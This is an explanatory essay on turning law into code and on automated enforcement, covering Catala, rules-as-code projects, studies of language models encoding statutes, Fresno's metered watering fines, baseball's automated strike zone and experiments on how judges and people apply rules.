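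The team had claimed less than Leith's attack might suggest. They wrote that they had not addressed the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning and had run only a limited number of test cases. But the case of the abandoned infant supports part of his criticism, since the team knew the program was wrong only because they already understood the rule's purpose.

### Catala and the order of exceptions

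Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions many pages later. In an ordinary programming language, the coder has to combine them into one long chain of conditions, which no longer resembles the law and is hard for a lawyer to check. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed Catala, a language they introduced in 2021, to avoid this problem.

The basic unit of Catala is a default expression, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes as a condition, a result and a list of exceptions. The program returns the result if the condition is true and no exception applies. When a later article adds an exception, the coder writes it beside that article without changing the general rule.

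Suppose a statute sets a monthly benefit of €100 for each child, but €120 for single parents and €90 in overseas territories. A single parent in an overseas territory falls under both exceptions. An ordinary program would apply whichever exception its code checks first. A program written in Catala stops with an error if two exceptions conflict and nobody has ranked them. The coder then has to find out which one prevails, and may discover that the statute doesn't say.

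The researchers tried Catala on French family benefits and found a bug in existing software, though accounts differ on which software had it. *Closing the Loop* reports that the production software of the national family benefits fund had diverged from what the legislature intended. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, reports instead that Catala's results matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, a separate open-source system.

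The cleanest results have come from French income tax. Bae reports that Mlang, a system built to run the French tax rules, passed all 476 usable test cases that the tax administration's lawyers had written for 2018. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a related language, M++, that follows the tax code "section by section, clause by clause". The results were less clean for housing benefits, where legal analysis and interviews uncovered many small interpretive decisions that coders had made.

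### Rules as code in government

Around 2018, governments began to consider turning legislation into code themselves. This approach, called rules as code, means publishing legislation in a form a computer can execute, alongside or instead of ordinary text. At present every bank, payroll company and agency writes its own version of the same rules. If the government published one version, they could all use it, and citizens could check what they were entitled to.

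In New Zealand, officials from several agencies spent three weeks in 2018 working on the laws about holiday pay and rebates on local property taxes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, promoted turning legislation into code in a 2020 report. In Australia, the state of New South Wales released a coded version of its rules on community gaming, which cover activities such as charity raffles. The national science agency also worked with university lawyers on encoding federal legislation. Most of these projects encoded existing laws, although some supporters would prefer to draft the text and the code together.

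A working prototype of encoded legislation is weak evidence that its answers are legally right. Errors matter more in a shared official version, because they reach everyone who uses it. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) write in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that people long treated encoding as a largely literal translation, and that researchers now question whether a literal approach works. Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, who studied the idea in New Zealand, likewise concluded that encoding a statute means interpreting it.

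If so, governments need to decide what happens when the code and the text disagree. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes keeping the provision's ordinary wording, which courts would interpret as usual, alongside code that would have only as much authority as the legislation gave it. It also reports a view among Australian commentators that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, and that a provision requiring judgment needs a human decision-maker.

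### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

Speed limits are among the most prescriptive rules. In most places speeding is a strict liability offence, so the driver's intentions and knowledge are irrelevant. *Strict-ish liability*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, notes that it should therefore be easy to write an algorithm that compares a car's speed with the limit.

In an experiment they presented in 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti gave 52 programmers the speed limits for an hour-long commute and the speeds recorded by a sensor in a car. Each programmer independently wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. The researchers asked one group to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent. They gave a third group a detailed software specification that had been through legal review.

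The programmers all worked from the same trip, but the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), an account of the presentation, reports that some programmers penalised every violation while others tolerated minor ones. They also had to decide what counts as one violation. A police officer with a speed gun usually measures a car once, but a sensor produces a continuous stream of readings. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes the researchers asking whether each reading should be a separate offence or a run of consecutive readings should count as one. If the sensor takes a reading every second and a driver does 54 in a 50 zone for a minute and a half, the driver could get 90 tickets, one ticket or none.

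Some of this spread is unsurprising, because the researchers gave two of the groups different instructions. The third group is more informative, because its specification, which lawyers had reviewed, reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them.

After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub, all but one said no, and the exception said she would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. The programmers who refused may have thought strict enforcement was unfair, or they may not have trusted code they had written for an exercise.

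The researchers warned against leaving such choices to outside contractors, because details that seemed minor turned out to need a decision from someone with rule-making authority. Harry Surden, the law professor who moderated the session, pointed out that tax preparation software already contains many judgments about what the law means, and that the US tax authority accepts them largely without question.

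### When lawyers encode the same statute

The 2013 programmers had no legal training, but a later study also found little similarity between encodings by people who had it. In late 2020 an Australian research team asked three legally trained assistants to encode four sections of the country's Copyright Act. The sections let people use protected work for purposes such as study, criticism, parody and news reporting. The assistants worked separately for a week and were not allowed to talk to each other. On average, their encodings were only 4.27 percent similar.

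At the start of the second week they spent two hours agreeing on a list of basic terms and then separately encoded three other sections. This time the similarity was 57.64 percent.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement. Two coders can name the same idea differently and still reach the same decision in every case, and a shared vocabulary removes much of that difference. The sections were also different in the second week, and three people are a very small sample. But the researchers found that the assistants had also interpreted the law differently. Some of the difficulties came from vague words and ambiguous sentences, and others from facts that nobody could settle in advance.

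Comparing the outcomes the encodings produce is more useful. Bae cites a 2026 study by Coppola of competing readings of Italy's electoral law. When applied to the 2022 election data, the readings produced different lists of elected deputies, and only one matched the official result.

Encoding by hand is also slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) reports anecdotal evidence from large projects that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. This is a large part of the appeal of using language models instead.

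### Language models as coders

Getting a model to produce code that runs is no longer difficult. *Closing the Loop* cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, wrote valid Catala for French tax law 88.8 percent of the time after seeing a few examples. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used an older model, GPT-4o, to turn the data-breach laws of 13 US states into Python code, and nearly all of it compiled.

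But code that runs can still misstate the law. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) describes a small test from January 2024 in which GPT-4 translated four invented rules into code. One rule required anyone who was not wearing a tie, or who was blond, to leave the room. The code looked reasonable, but it required everyone to leave, including a woman with a tie and dark hair. Three of the four translations contained an error of this kind, and Wiles noticed them only while preparing the paper. The test shows how easily a motivated reviewer can miss a wrong rule, but it doesn't measure how often current models fail, because it covers only four sentences and one long-outdated model.

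Horner and colleagues tested how well eight models could turn an Australian code for handling telephone customers' complaints into computer rules. They scored each generated rule on five points, such as whether it had the right preconditions, and halved the score for any passage the model had encoded incompletely. The models' rules often resembled versions written by experts. Some mistakes were small but legally important, such as requiring all of several conditions when any one should have been enough.

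Language models do better when someone has already made some of the choices. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) used 95 decision models that experts wrote by hand for Dutch planning law. Telling the language model which inputs and outputs to use made its versions 37 to 54 percent more similar in structure to the experts' versions. In the U-turn example, this would be like telling the coder to check the city's list of signs. Similar structure did not guarantee the same decisions, so the study treats structural similarity and agreement on decisions as complementary measures.

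In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) compared models' decisions directly. They had nine leading models encode ten provisions of EU law, each as a tree of yes-or-no conditions, and used a logic solver to find every combination of facts on which two versions of the same provision gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half differed on at least one combination. Pairs that shared more of their structure were hardly more likely to give the same answers.

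The disagreements had different causes. One concerned a system, sold to the police, that infers people's race from their faces. Four of the models' versions prohibited it under the EU's AI Act and four allowed it, because the Act's exception for law enforcement can be read in two ways. Commentators on the Act are divided over the same wording. In another case, about a gym contract, one model mistook a rule about the burden of proof for an extra condition that the customer had to meet.

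Comparing versions cannot reveal a mistake that they all share, and Vernie and Grabmair also found one such mistake. They gave the models only the text of each article, without the definitions, guidance and court rulings that a lawyer would consult, so the models' outputs might agree more in a realistic setting.

Bae's study, published in November 2026, is the most informative of these tests because it checks the programs against companies' own reports of their legal status rather than a researcher's reading of the law. Korean companies that count as small or medium-sized receive tax and other benefits. Whether a company qualifies depends on its revenue and assets, and on transitional provisions that protected some companies after the rules changed in 2015. Listed companies state their status in their annual reports, which gave Bae 10,901 yearly records from 1,677 companies.

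Bae wrote a program by hand and asked four language models to write their own. The table shows the results for the main model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Program | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with companies' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, given exactly the right provisions | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Gemini, given no legal text | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| Bae's own program | – | 89.1% |

The model's answers almost always matched Bae's reading of the law, but both were wrong about one time in nine when judged by the companies' reports. Most studies report only how closely the model's answers match the researcher's own reading.

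The reports can also be wrong, since companies can misjudge their own status or copy last year's sentence. Bae examined a sample of 60 disagreements and traced about a third to rules on corporate independence that the program left out, and about a quarter to events before the data began. On this evidence, missing facts and omitted rules caused more of the errors than bad translation did.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from ambiguity in the law. One transitional provision protected certain companies until March 2018, but it is unclear whether they could then claim a further three-year grace period. The two readings give different answers for 189 of the yearly records, and the companies' reports support the stricter reading in 130 of those. Bae found no court or ministry ruling on the point. A practising lawyer who reviewed it also preferred the stricter reading but recommended presenting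 both. A program that gives each company a single answer has to use one reading or the other.

### Which laws can be coded

Wiles argues that we should formalise the law that can be formalised and ought to be executable. On this account, tax, financial regulation, data protection and rules for operating machines can be coded, but constitutional interpretation cannot. Tax software works because it mostly does arithmetic on numbers that someone has already recorded. Terms such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are hard to code because lawmakers chose them to leave room for context.

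The French tax results fit this argument well. But whole fields of law rarely consist only of rules a program can apply or only of rules that need judgment. Bae's Korean rules concern revenue and dates but still contain an open legal question. EU data protection law lets a company process personal data if its legitimate interests outweigh those of the person concerned, which calls for evaluative judgment. Even a constitution has provisions that a simple program could apply, such as the requirement that a US president be at least 35.

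A single scheme can contain both kinds of provision. Bae looked at German rules under which hospitals may perform certain procedures only if they expect to do enough of them each year. The minimum is a number that a program can check, but insurers may reject a hospital's forecast only if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Over four years, the share of hospitals below the minimum that were still allowed to perform the procedures rose from 34 to 64 percent, and a program that checked only the number could not have reproduced those decisions.

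Sorting individual conditions therefore makes more sense than sorting fields of law. *Fundamental Limits on Automation of Legal Reasoning* suggests automating questions where unexpected factors are unlikely to matter and where the user has the necessary information. The second requirement can rule out a simple calculation. For example, a tool that tells people whether they receive enough spousal support usually needs the other spouse's income, which the user may not know.

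The Nationality Act program offers a practical way to handle a statute that mixes conditions a program can check with conditions that need human judgment. For the claimant who lives with her sister, a program could check every condition except risk of poverty, then report that she qualifies provided that an official finds she is at risk.

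## Field studies of enforcing every violation

Most drivers who break a speed limit go unpunished because police can watch only a few roads. Sensors can now catch nearly every violation of some rules, and software can issue the penalties. Full enforcement, which many legal scholars call perfect enforcement, means detecting and penalising every violation of a rule. Many of these scholars oppose it. Their arguments were largely speculative until a Californian city tried near-full enforcement of its water-use rules and Major League Baseball (MLB) spent seven years developing a machine to apply one of its best-known rules.

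### Laws written for lenient enforcement

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that lawmakers probably assumed enforcement would be expensive. Someone had to notice each offence, investigate it and take it to court, so officials pursued only the cases that seemed worth the effort. A penalty that is reasonable when few offences are pursued can become absurd when every offence is punished. In their earlier experiment with 52 programmers, a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets for a one-hour trip.

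They propose that agencies deliberately keep some of this inefficiency. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and suggest that an agency that automates one stage should preserve human effort at another. In Modesto, California, red-light cameras flagged about 40 cars a day, and a police officer spent a few hours each morning checking the photographs and rejected about 20 percent of the cases. Iowa City went much further and banned automated traffic tickets unless an officer is at the scene, sees the violation and issues the ticket there, which gives up most of the benefit of using a camera.

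The Modesto figure is good evidence for having a person check the photographs but weaker evidence for leniency, because the officer mostly described problems of proof, such as a blurred picture or a large vehicle blocking the view of the line.

Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, considers technology that prevents an offence, such as a car that senses alcohol on the driver's breath or skin and refuses to start. He suggests that people may accept a ban on minor misconduct on the understanding that it won't be fully enforced. He also worries that such technology could hinder protest and legal reform. Opponents of the Vietnam War burned their draft cards and civil rights activists held sit-ins, and breaking the law was part of their message. The US Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage after Mildred and Richard Loving challenged their convictions for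 breaking it. If the state could have made the offence impossible, they would have had no convictions to challenge. A blog post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2010) gives the example of Henry David Thoreau, who could not have refused to pay his tax if the government had deducted it from his pay.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) extends this worry to AI agents that could find and punish even the smallest offences. Kolt expects that such agents could police online conversation, and that people who want to challenge a law might face sanctions before they reached a court. Full enforcement would also give great power to whoever controls the agents, whether a company or an authoritarian government. These are forecasts rather than findings, because Kolt is writing about systems more capable than people.

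Rich's argument about test cases applies much more to prevention than to punishment. If a car will not start, the driver cannot commit the offence and there is nobody to prosecute. A camera that fines every speeding driver still gives thousands of people a reason to go to court. Protesters can also still break a law that the state always punishes, although fewer may be willing to.

### The case against selective enforcement

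Officials who enforce a law only some of the time have to choose whom to enforce it against. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge this problem and quote the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who argues that police authority makes stereotyping especially dangerous. Officers often stop drivers for minor traffic violations as a pretext to look for evidence of other crimes. When they repeatedly single out members of one racial or ethnic group, they alienate the whole community. Joh thinks widespread automated traffic enforcement could change policing dramatically by removing the need for most of these stops.

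Rich makes a similar point about drunk driving. Critics of sobriety checkpoints complain that police can place them in poor or minority neighbourhoods. Police generally arrest only about 1 percent of the drivers they stop at checkpoints. Alcohol sensors in all new cars would treat all their drivers alike. Cameras do not necessarily do so, because someone decides which streets get them.

Leniency also harms people. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009. According to Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich opposes prevention in some cases but accepts it for strict-liability crimes, where he thinks it could be sensible if governments carry it out well.

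Another reply is that if nobody could tolerate a law under full enforcement, the legislature should change it. Patchy enforcement lets legislators avoid doing so. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren calls strict laws with weak enforcement "optimal hypocrisy". The strict wording satisfies activists, and the weak enforcement spares the larger number of voters with moderate views. His example is a Maryland highway with a 55-mile-per-hour limit, where a driver who obeyed the limit would risk being hit from behind.

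Rich cites Christina Mulligan, who argues that people should not confuse objections to a law with objections to the technology that enforces it. Rich disagrees, because people who cannot break a rule may come to obey it without asking whether it makes sense. Van Doren expects voters who feel the full force of a bad law to notice it and complain, while Rich and Kolt fear that the pressure for reform would fade.

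### Water meters in Fresno

Since the mid-1990s, Fresno, California, has limited outdoor watering in summer to three nights a week. In 2016 the city had five part-time inspectors for more than 100,000 homes, and they issued 3,113 fines. In *Man vs. Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) estimate that 68 percent of households broke the rule at least once that summer and that the city penalised 0.4 percent of violations.

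By then the city could have caught far more of them. It had installed a smart meter at every single-family home by 2013, and each meter sends a reading every fifteen minutes. The readings don't show whether the water went to a lawn sprinkler or a shower, so the city presumed that a household was watering outdoors if it used more than 300 gallons in an hour. Coders make the same kind of substitution when they encode a statute. The presumption would miss a household that watered slowly on the wrong night and could penalize one with a serious leak.

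The researchers and the city ran a randomised experiment from July to September 2018. They assigned nearly 90,000 households to twelve groups, which differed in how the city detected violations, how much water counted as excessive and how large the fines were. The table shows the share of households in each group.

| Method of detection | Full fines | Half fines | Quarter fines |
|---|---|---|---|
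| Inspectors | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Meter, over 300 gallons an hour | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Meter, over 500 gallons an hour | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Meter, over 700 gallons an hour | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Fresno mailed every household a notice explaining how it would detect violations and what the fines were. Under the full schedule, a household got a warning in the first month with a violation, a $50 fine in the second and a $100 fine in the third. The city penalised each household for only one violation a month, so a household that broke the rule ten times in August paid no more than one that broke it once. The city detected nearly every violation but deliberately did not punish them all, to limit the burden on residents and political discontent.

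The next table compares the nine groups with metered enforcement to the largest group, which had inspectors and full fines. The call and fine amounts come from *A Three-Month Randomized Controlled Trial of Automated Enforcement*, a review by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study.

| Outcome | Inspectors | Meters |
|---|---|---|
| Households fined | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Average fine per household per month | $0.03 | $2.35 |
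| Violations per household per month | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Households with a violation in a given month | 51% | 47% |
| Households calling the utility in a given month | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Metered enforcement cut water use by 2.9 percent, or about 17 gallons per household per day. The strictest version, with the 300-gallon threshold and full fines, cut it by 6.3 percent. Households continued to use less water in October and November, after the summer restrictions had ended.

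Nearly half of the metered households still broke the rule each month, partly because the study counted any hour above 300 gallons as a violation. Most of these households faced a penalty only above 500 or 700 gallons. Browne and colleagues also point out that many people set their sprinkler timers at the start of summer and may not have bothered to change them for a three-month pilot. A permanent programme might have had a larger effect.

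Reducing the fines had little effect on water use or complaints. This could mean people care more about getting caught than about the amount, although the fines appeared only on the following month's bill, and residents may not have paid much attention to them.

A rule about watering hours can also shift water use to other times without reducing the total. West, Fairlie and colleagues, in *Automated Enforcement of Irrigation Regulations and Social Pressure for Water Conservation*, found that automated warnings substantially reduced water use but moved some of it to hours the rules did not cover. Households that shifted their use complied but partly defeated the purpose of the rules. The Fresno study tested for the same shift and did not find it.

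### Why Fresno stopped

The number of households calling to complain or dispute a penalty rose by 1,102 percent. Very few had called before, so even under metered enforcement only about 1 percent of households called in a given month. The calls still overwhelmed the utility, which stopped issuing penalties for twelve days in August to catch up with its backlog.

Many callers did not understand the policy. Most calls began with a question about the notice or a justification for the water use, such as concern for the lawn, and ended with a request for help with the sprinkler timer. Other callers alleged that the meter was faulty or did not want the city to use their data. Some of the anger was about the experiment, because neighbours could face different thresholds and fines by lottery, which would not happen under a permanent scheme.

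Residents also called members of the city council, some of whom raised concerns about "Big Brother" policies. The city suspended fines the day after the pilot ended. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to halve the maximum fine to $100, allow more hours of watering and raise the threshold to 400 gallons an hour. It also barred the city from fining people based on meter readings, so Fresno went back to relying on its inspectors.

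Hartzog and colleagues can point to Fresno as a place where people had put up with a strict law because the city hardly enforced it. But the outcome does not fit the fear that full enforcement would prevent reform, and is roughly what Van Doren's account predicts. The restrictions had been in place for more than twenty years, and the council relaxed them within about seven months of the pilot's end.

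Metered enforcement reduced water use by a similar percentage across income groups, but wealthy households and heavy users complained more than others. A council that changes its rules in response to complaints may therefore favor those residents. The study also cannot show whether the new rule is better than the old one, because it did not examine how much outdoor watering the city should allow.

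### Baseball's automated strike zone

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball past a batter, who tries to hit it. If the batter does not swing, an umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible area above a marker on the ground called home plate. The umpire calls the pitch a strike if it did and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

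In 2019 MLB began testing the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), which uses cameras to track each pitch. In *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) studied how the league designed it. Between December 2024 and December 2025 they interviewed seven MLB executives and eleven fans, watched the system at spring training and minor league games, attended two umpire training camps, and read historical records and roughly forty news articles. They interviewed no players or umpires in depth, and the league directed them to the executives, so their account largely reflects how MLB explains its own choices.

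The rulebook defines the strike zone precisely, as a three-dimensional box over the plate that extends from just below the kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, measured when the batter is ready to swing. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through any part of the box. The league nevertheless changed the coded version of the zone repeatedly. Wang and colleagues pieced together the main versions from press reports, which sometimes disagreed about dates.

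| Year | Top of zone | Bottom of zone | Width | Shape | Which pitches the machine called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Based on height | Based on height | 17 inches | Box | All |
| 2020 | Based on height | Based on height | 19 inches | Box | All |
| 2021 | 56% of height | 28% of height | 19 inches | Flat, tested in two positions | All |
| 2022 | 51% of height | 27% of height | 19 inches | Flat, tested in two positions | All in some games, appeals in others |
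| 2023 | Based on stance | Based on stance | 17 inches | Flat, middle of plate | All in some games, appeals in others |
| 2024 | 53.5% of height | 27% of height | 17 inches | Flat, middle of plate | Appeals only |

For a six-foot batter, the final version puts the top of the zone 38.5 inches above the ground and the bottom at 19.4 inches. Moving the top from 56 to 51 percent of his height lowers it by 3.6 inches, more than the width of a baseball.

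The league tried to follow the rulebook by measuring each batter's stance, but the tracking system had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder. Officials also worried that the data would be unreliable, so they went back to basing the strike zone on standing height. As a result, crouching does not lower the machine's zone as it would under the rulebook.

MLB chose the percentages for a different reason, which was to get more batters to hit the ball, because fans enjoy the action. A smaller zone reduced strikeouts, as the league expected, but it also increased walks. The league settled on 53.5 and 27 percent because they made the zone slightly smaller than the one umpires were using and slightly reduced strikeouts.

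### The curveball problem

The first version of ABS used a box as the strike zone, as the rulebook requires, and players complained about how it called curveballs. A curveball drops sharply as it crosses the plate, so it can clip the edge of the box even though it looks far too low or too high to hit. Under the rulebook such a pitch is a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball.

The machine had shown that the written rule differed from the one people played by, and the league had to choose between them. It asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes. One executive recalled their warning that if they called such a pitch a strike, "the dugouts are going to go crazy" (dugouts are the teams' benches). MLB replaced the box with a flat plane. It first tested the plane at the front of the plate, where some of these curveballs still counted as strikes, and then moved it to the middle.

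Schauer's distinction between a rule and its purpose helps explain the umpires' habit. The strike zone is supposed to cover pitches a batter can reasonably hit, but the box also includes some they cannot. Umpires had been quietly correcting for this. The league then wrote their correction into the software without changing the rulebook.

### The machine on appeal

MLB also had to decide how much of the umpire's job to give to a machine. In its 2024 survey, 54 percent of players and coaches preferred to have umpires call every pitch and let teams appeal to the machine, 38 percent wanted umpires alone, and 8 percent wanted the machine to call every pitch. Fans were more open to full automation, with 23 percent in favor, but 47 percent preferred appeals and 30 percent wanted umpires alone.

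One reason is that full automation would remove a skill that many people in baseball admire. Catchers move subtly as they receive a pitch to make it look more like a strike to the umpire, which has no effect on a camera. Players and fans treat this as an art, though an outsider might call it cheating.

The league chose the appeal system and introduced it in regular-season games in 2026. According to the *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, MLB's data site, only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the machine confirms the umpire's call. In minor league games in 2024, teams challenged about 1 percent of pitches.

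*Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports that the automated ball-strike (ABS) system overturned more than half of the challenged calls in its first season. Players challenge the calls they think are mistakes, so this figure is not the umpires' overall error rate. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers part of the season, shows that catchers won 59 percent of their challenges and batters 47 percent.

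When a baseball player appeals a call, the machine's decision is final. In Modesto, by contrast, red-light cameras flagged suspected violations and a police officer decided whether to uphold them. Most proposals for human oversight resemble Modesto's arrangement. Baseball's works because both sides accept the machine as neutral. Wang and colleagues attribute much of that trust to a ten-second animation of the pitch that the stadium shows after each challenge. One fan estimated from the animation that the system was "99% accurate". The league does not publish regular accuracy figures, although officials told The New York Times in 2025 that the median error was 0.17 inches. Fans also cannot tell from the animation that the strike zone it displays differs from the one in the rulebook.

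### What a sport can show about law

At his confirmation hearing, US Chief Justice John Roberts compared a judge to an umpire who calls balls and strikes, meaning that judges apply rules others have made. The history of ABS suggests that even calling balls and strikes involves more choices than the comparison implies. Automating a rule about the position of a ball took seven years, so an agency should be skeptical of a contractor who promises to encode a benefits statute within a few months.

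Baseball is also useful because it allows experiments that a government could rarely run, such as redefining a criminal offence every year to see which version people prefer. The league tried different rules in its minor leagues, measured the effects on millions of identical decisions and asked the people involved what they thought.

But a pitch differs from a legal case in ways that matter for full enforcement. An umpire already calls every pitch, so automation does not punish thousands of people who used to go free. A wrong call hurts one team and helps the other by the same amount, and many errors cancel out over a season, but nothing offsets a wrongful fine for the resident who receives it. Baseball can limit challenges because choosing when to use them is part of the game, but a court could not refuse to hear a defendant's challenge because she had already used up two.

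MLB also controls both the rulebook and the software. Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. This fits baseball, where a pitcher who loses a challenge cannot ask anyone to compare the machine's zone with the written one, but it fits law poorly. If a city's software fines people for something the statute allows, they can ask a court to cancel the fines, and the court will look at the statute. People who never go to court may still experience the software as the rule, which is a good reason to make it match the statute.

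### Writing the tolerance into the rule

Speed cameras raise the same problem as the curveball. Many issue fines only when a driver exceeds the posted limit by several miles per hour. Wang and colleagues say this is because the equipment has a margin of error and because drivers are used to police officers ignoring small violations. Red-light cameras often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for similar reasons. When an agency or its contractor sets the tolerance privately, drivers do not know what rule will be applied to them, and no legislator has voted for it.

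A legislature can set the margin itself. California's Assembly Bill 645, passed in 2023, lets several cities test speed cameras but allows camera fines only for drivers going at least 11 miles per hour over the limit. The fine starts at $50 and rises in steps with the driver's speed. The posted limit stays the same, and a police officer can still stop someone for a smaller violation. Drivers can read the margin in the statute, and those who find it too strict or too generous know which legislators are responsible.

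Publishing a margin may encourage people to treat it as the real limit. Fresno's experiment offers some evidence on this. It randomly assigned households a threshold of 300, 500 or 700 gallons, and the city named the threshold in its violation notices. Households with higher thresholds saved less water but made fewer complaint calls to the utility. Smaller fines did little to reduce these calls.

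A margin also excuses only small violations. A driver taking an injured passenger to hospital at 20 miles per hour over the limit is well outside California's margin, but may have a much better excuse than someone who drifted to 12 over without noticing. The camera's record makes the first driver look like the worse offender, so a person has to be available to hear why she was speeding.

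## Experiments on how judges, language models and human reviewers apply rules

Hart and Fuller relied on their own sense of how people read a rule. Researchers have since put similar cases to members of the public, judges and language models, and counted the answers. They have also tested whether people who review a machine's recommendations notice its mistakes.

### The words of a rule against its purpose

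Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because noisy pets disturb the customers. An experimenter can build four cases from this rule:

| | Disturbs customers | Disturbs nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the words of the rule | A noisy dog | A well-behaved guide dog |
| Keeps to the words of the rule | A squawking parrot | A friend with no animal |

Nearly everyone should agree about the noisy dog and the friend. People's answers about the guide dog and the parrot show how much weight they give to the rule's text relative to its purpose.

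In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) gave sixteen such cases to 115 people recruited online. The cases covered four rules, including a ban on vehicles in a park. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that someone had broken the rule. Violating a rule's text raised the average rating by about three points, and defeating its purpose also raised it. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) also found that people use both text and purpose but rely more on the text.

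How much weight people give to a rule's text and its purpose depends on how they are asked to answer. In a 2023 experiment that Nunes and colleagues describe, one group had to answer within four seconds, while another had to wait fifteen seconds and write a short justification. In the faster group, breaking the text raised the share of people who saw a violation by about 48 percentage points, and defeating the purpose raised it by about 39. In the slower group, the figures were 66 and 24. Purpose seems to strongly influence first impressions, and people seem to rely more on the text when they stop to think. But the slower group also had to justify their answers, which is easier to do by citing the words of a rule, so the delay may not fully explain the difference.

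These participants were not judges, and their answers had no consequences. The experimenters also told them the purpose of each rule. In court, the parties often disagree about a rule's purpose, and a judge has to decide what it is before weighing it against the text.

### Asking about facts and asking about violations

Whether people see a violation also depends on what they are asked. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) had people label online comments and photographs of dogs, clothes and meals. Some participants answered only factual questions, such as whether a dog looked aggressive, without knowing that a rule was involved. Others read a rule, such as an apartment building's ban on aggressive dogs, and judged whether each photograph showed a violation.

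The researchers then applied the rule mechanically to the factual answers, so every dog someone had called aggressive counted as a violation. This method found more violations than the people who had read the rule did. The average difference between the two sets of labels ranged from 8 percent for a dress code to 20 percent for the dogs. People are apparently less willing to use a word like "aggressive" when it could lead to a pet's eviction.

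The choice of label matters to anyone who trains software to detect violations. Factual labels seem more neutral, and developers can reuse them for many rules, but models that Balagopalan and colleagues trained on them made significantly different judgments from those trained on people's judgments about the rule. In some tests, the choice of label affected performance more than the size of the dataset did.

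When the study was done, developers usually trained a separate classifier for each task. A modern language model can read the rule itself, but an agency recreates the old problem if it uses the model only to extract facts from a file and has a fixed program decide what follows from them. The experiment cannot show which labels are right. The people who knew the rule may have used good sense, or they may have been lenient toward dogs they liked.

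### Bail hearings in Houston

Experiments with invented cases do not settle how judges decide real ones. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. Under a 2019 court settlement, a rule automatically frees people arrested for most minor offences, while magistrates hold hearings and apply a standard for the more serious misdemeanours. A magistrate may require a secured bond, usually cash, only on "clear and convincing evidence" that the person may flee or endanger the public. Otherwise the person can leave on a personal bond, without paying first.

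The researchers had 22,361 usable cases from 21 magistrates, who granted a personal bond in 17.5 percent of them. For each magistrate, they looked for decision trees with at most five levels of questions that could reproduce the magistrate's decisions. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, in this case about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending charges.

For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a chart matched at least 85 percent of the decisions. But a chart that always led to refusal would have matched 82.5 percent of the full dataset, so the researchers also calculated a score that gives equal weight to both outcomes. For some magistrates, that score was still above 90 percent.

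A more serious problem is that the researchers had first removed the cases that none of the good charts for that magistrate could predict, about 18 percent of the total, which makes any remaining pattern look stronger. Before the removal, the best chart for each magistrate matched between 61 and 99 percent of decisions, and the average was about 78 percent.

Manchanda and colleagues justify the removal with what they found in the records of 100 such cases. Some contained errors on the form. In others, the magistrate knew of charges in another county that the database did not include. In a third group, the decision depended on details from the hearing. For example, two men faced the same charge of assaulting a family member. The man who had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle got a personal bond. The man who had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child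 did not.

The researchers describe all of this as noise, which is right for a study of flowcharts because the database doesn't record how badly someone was hurt. But the magistrate who distinguished between those two men was doing what the standard requires. The third group of removed cases is therefore evidence of judgment. A program built from the recorded facts would have treated both men alike.

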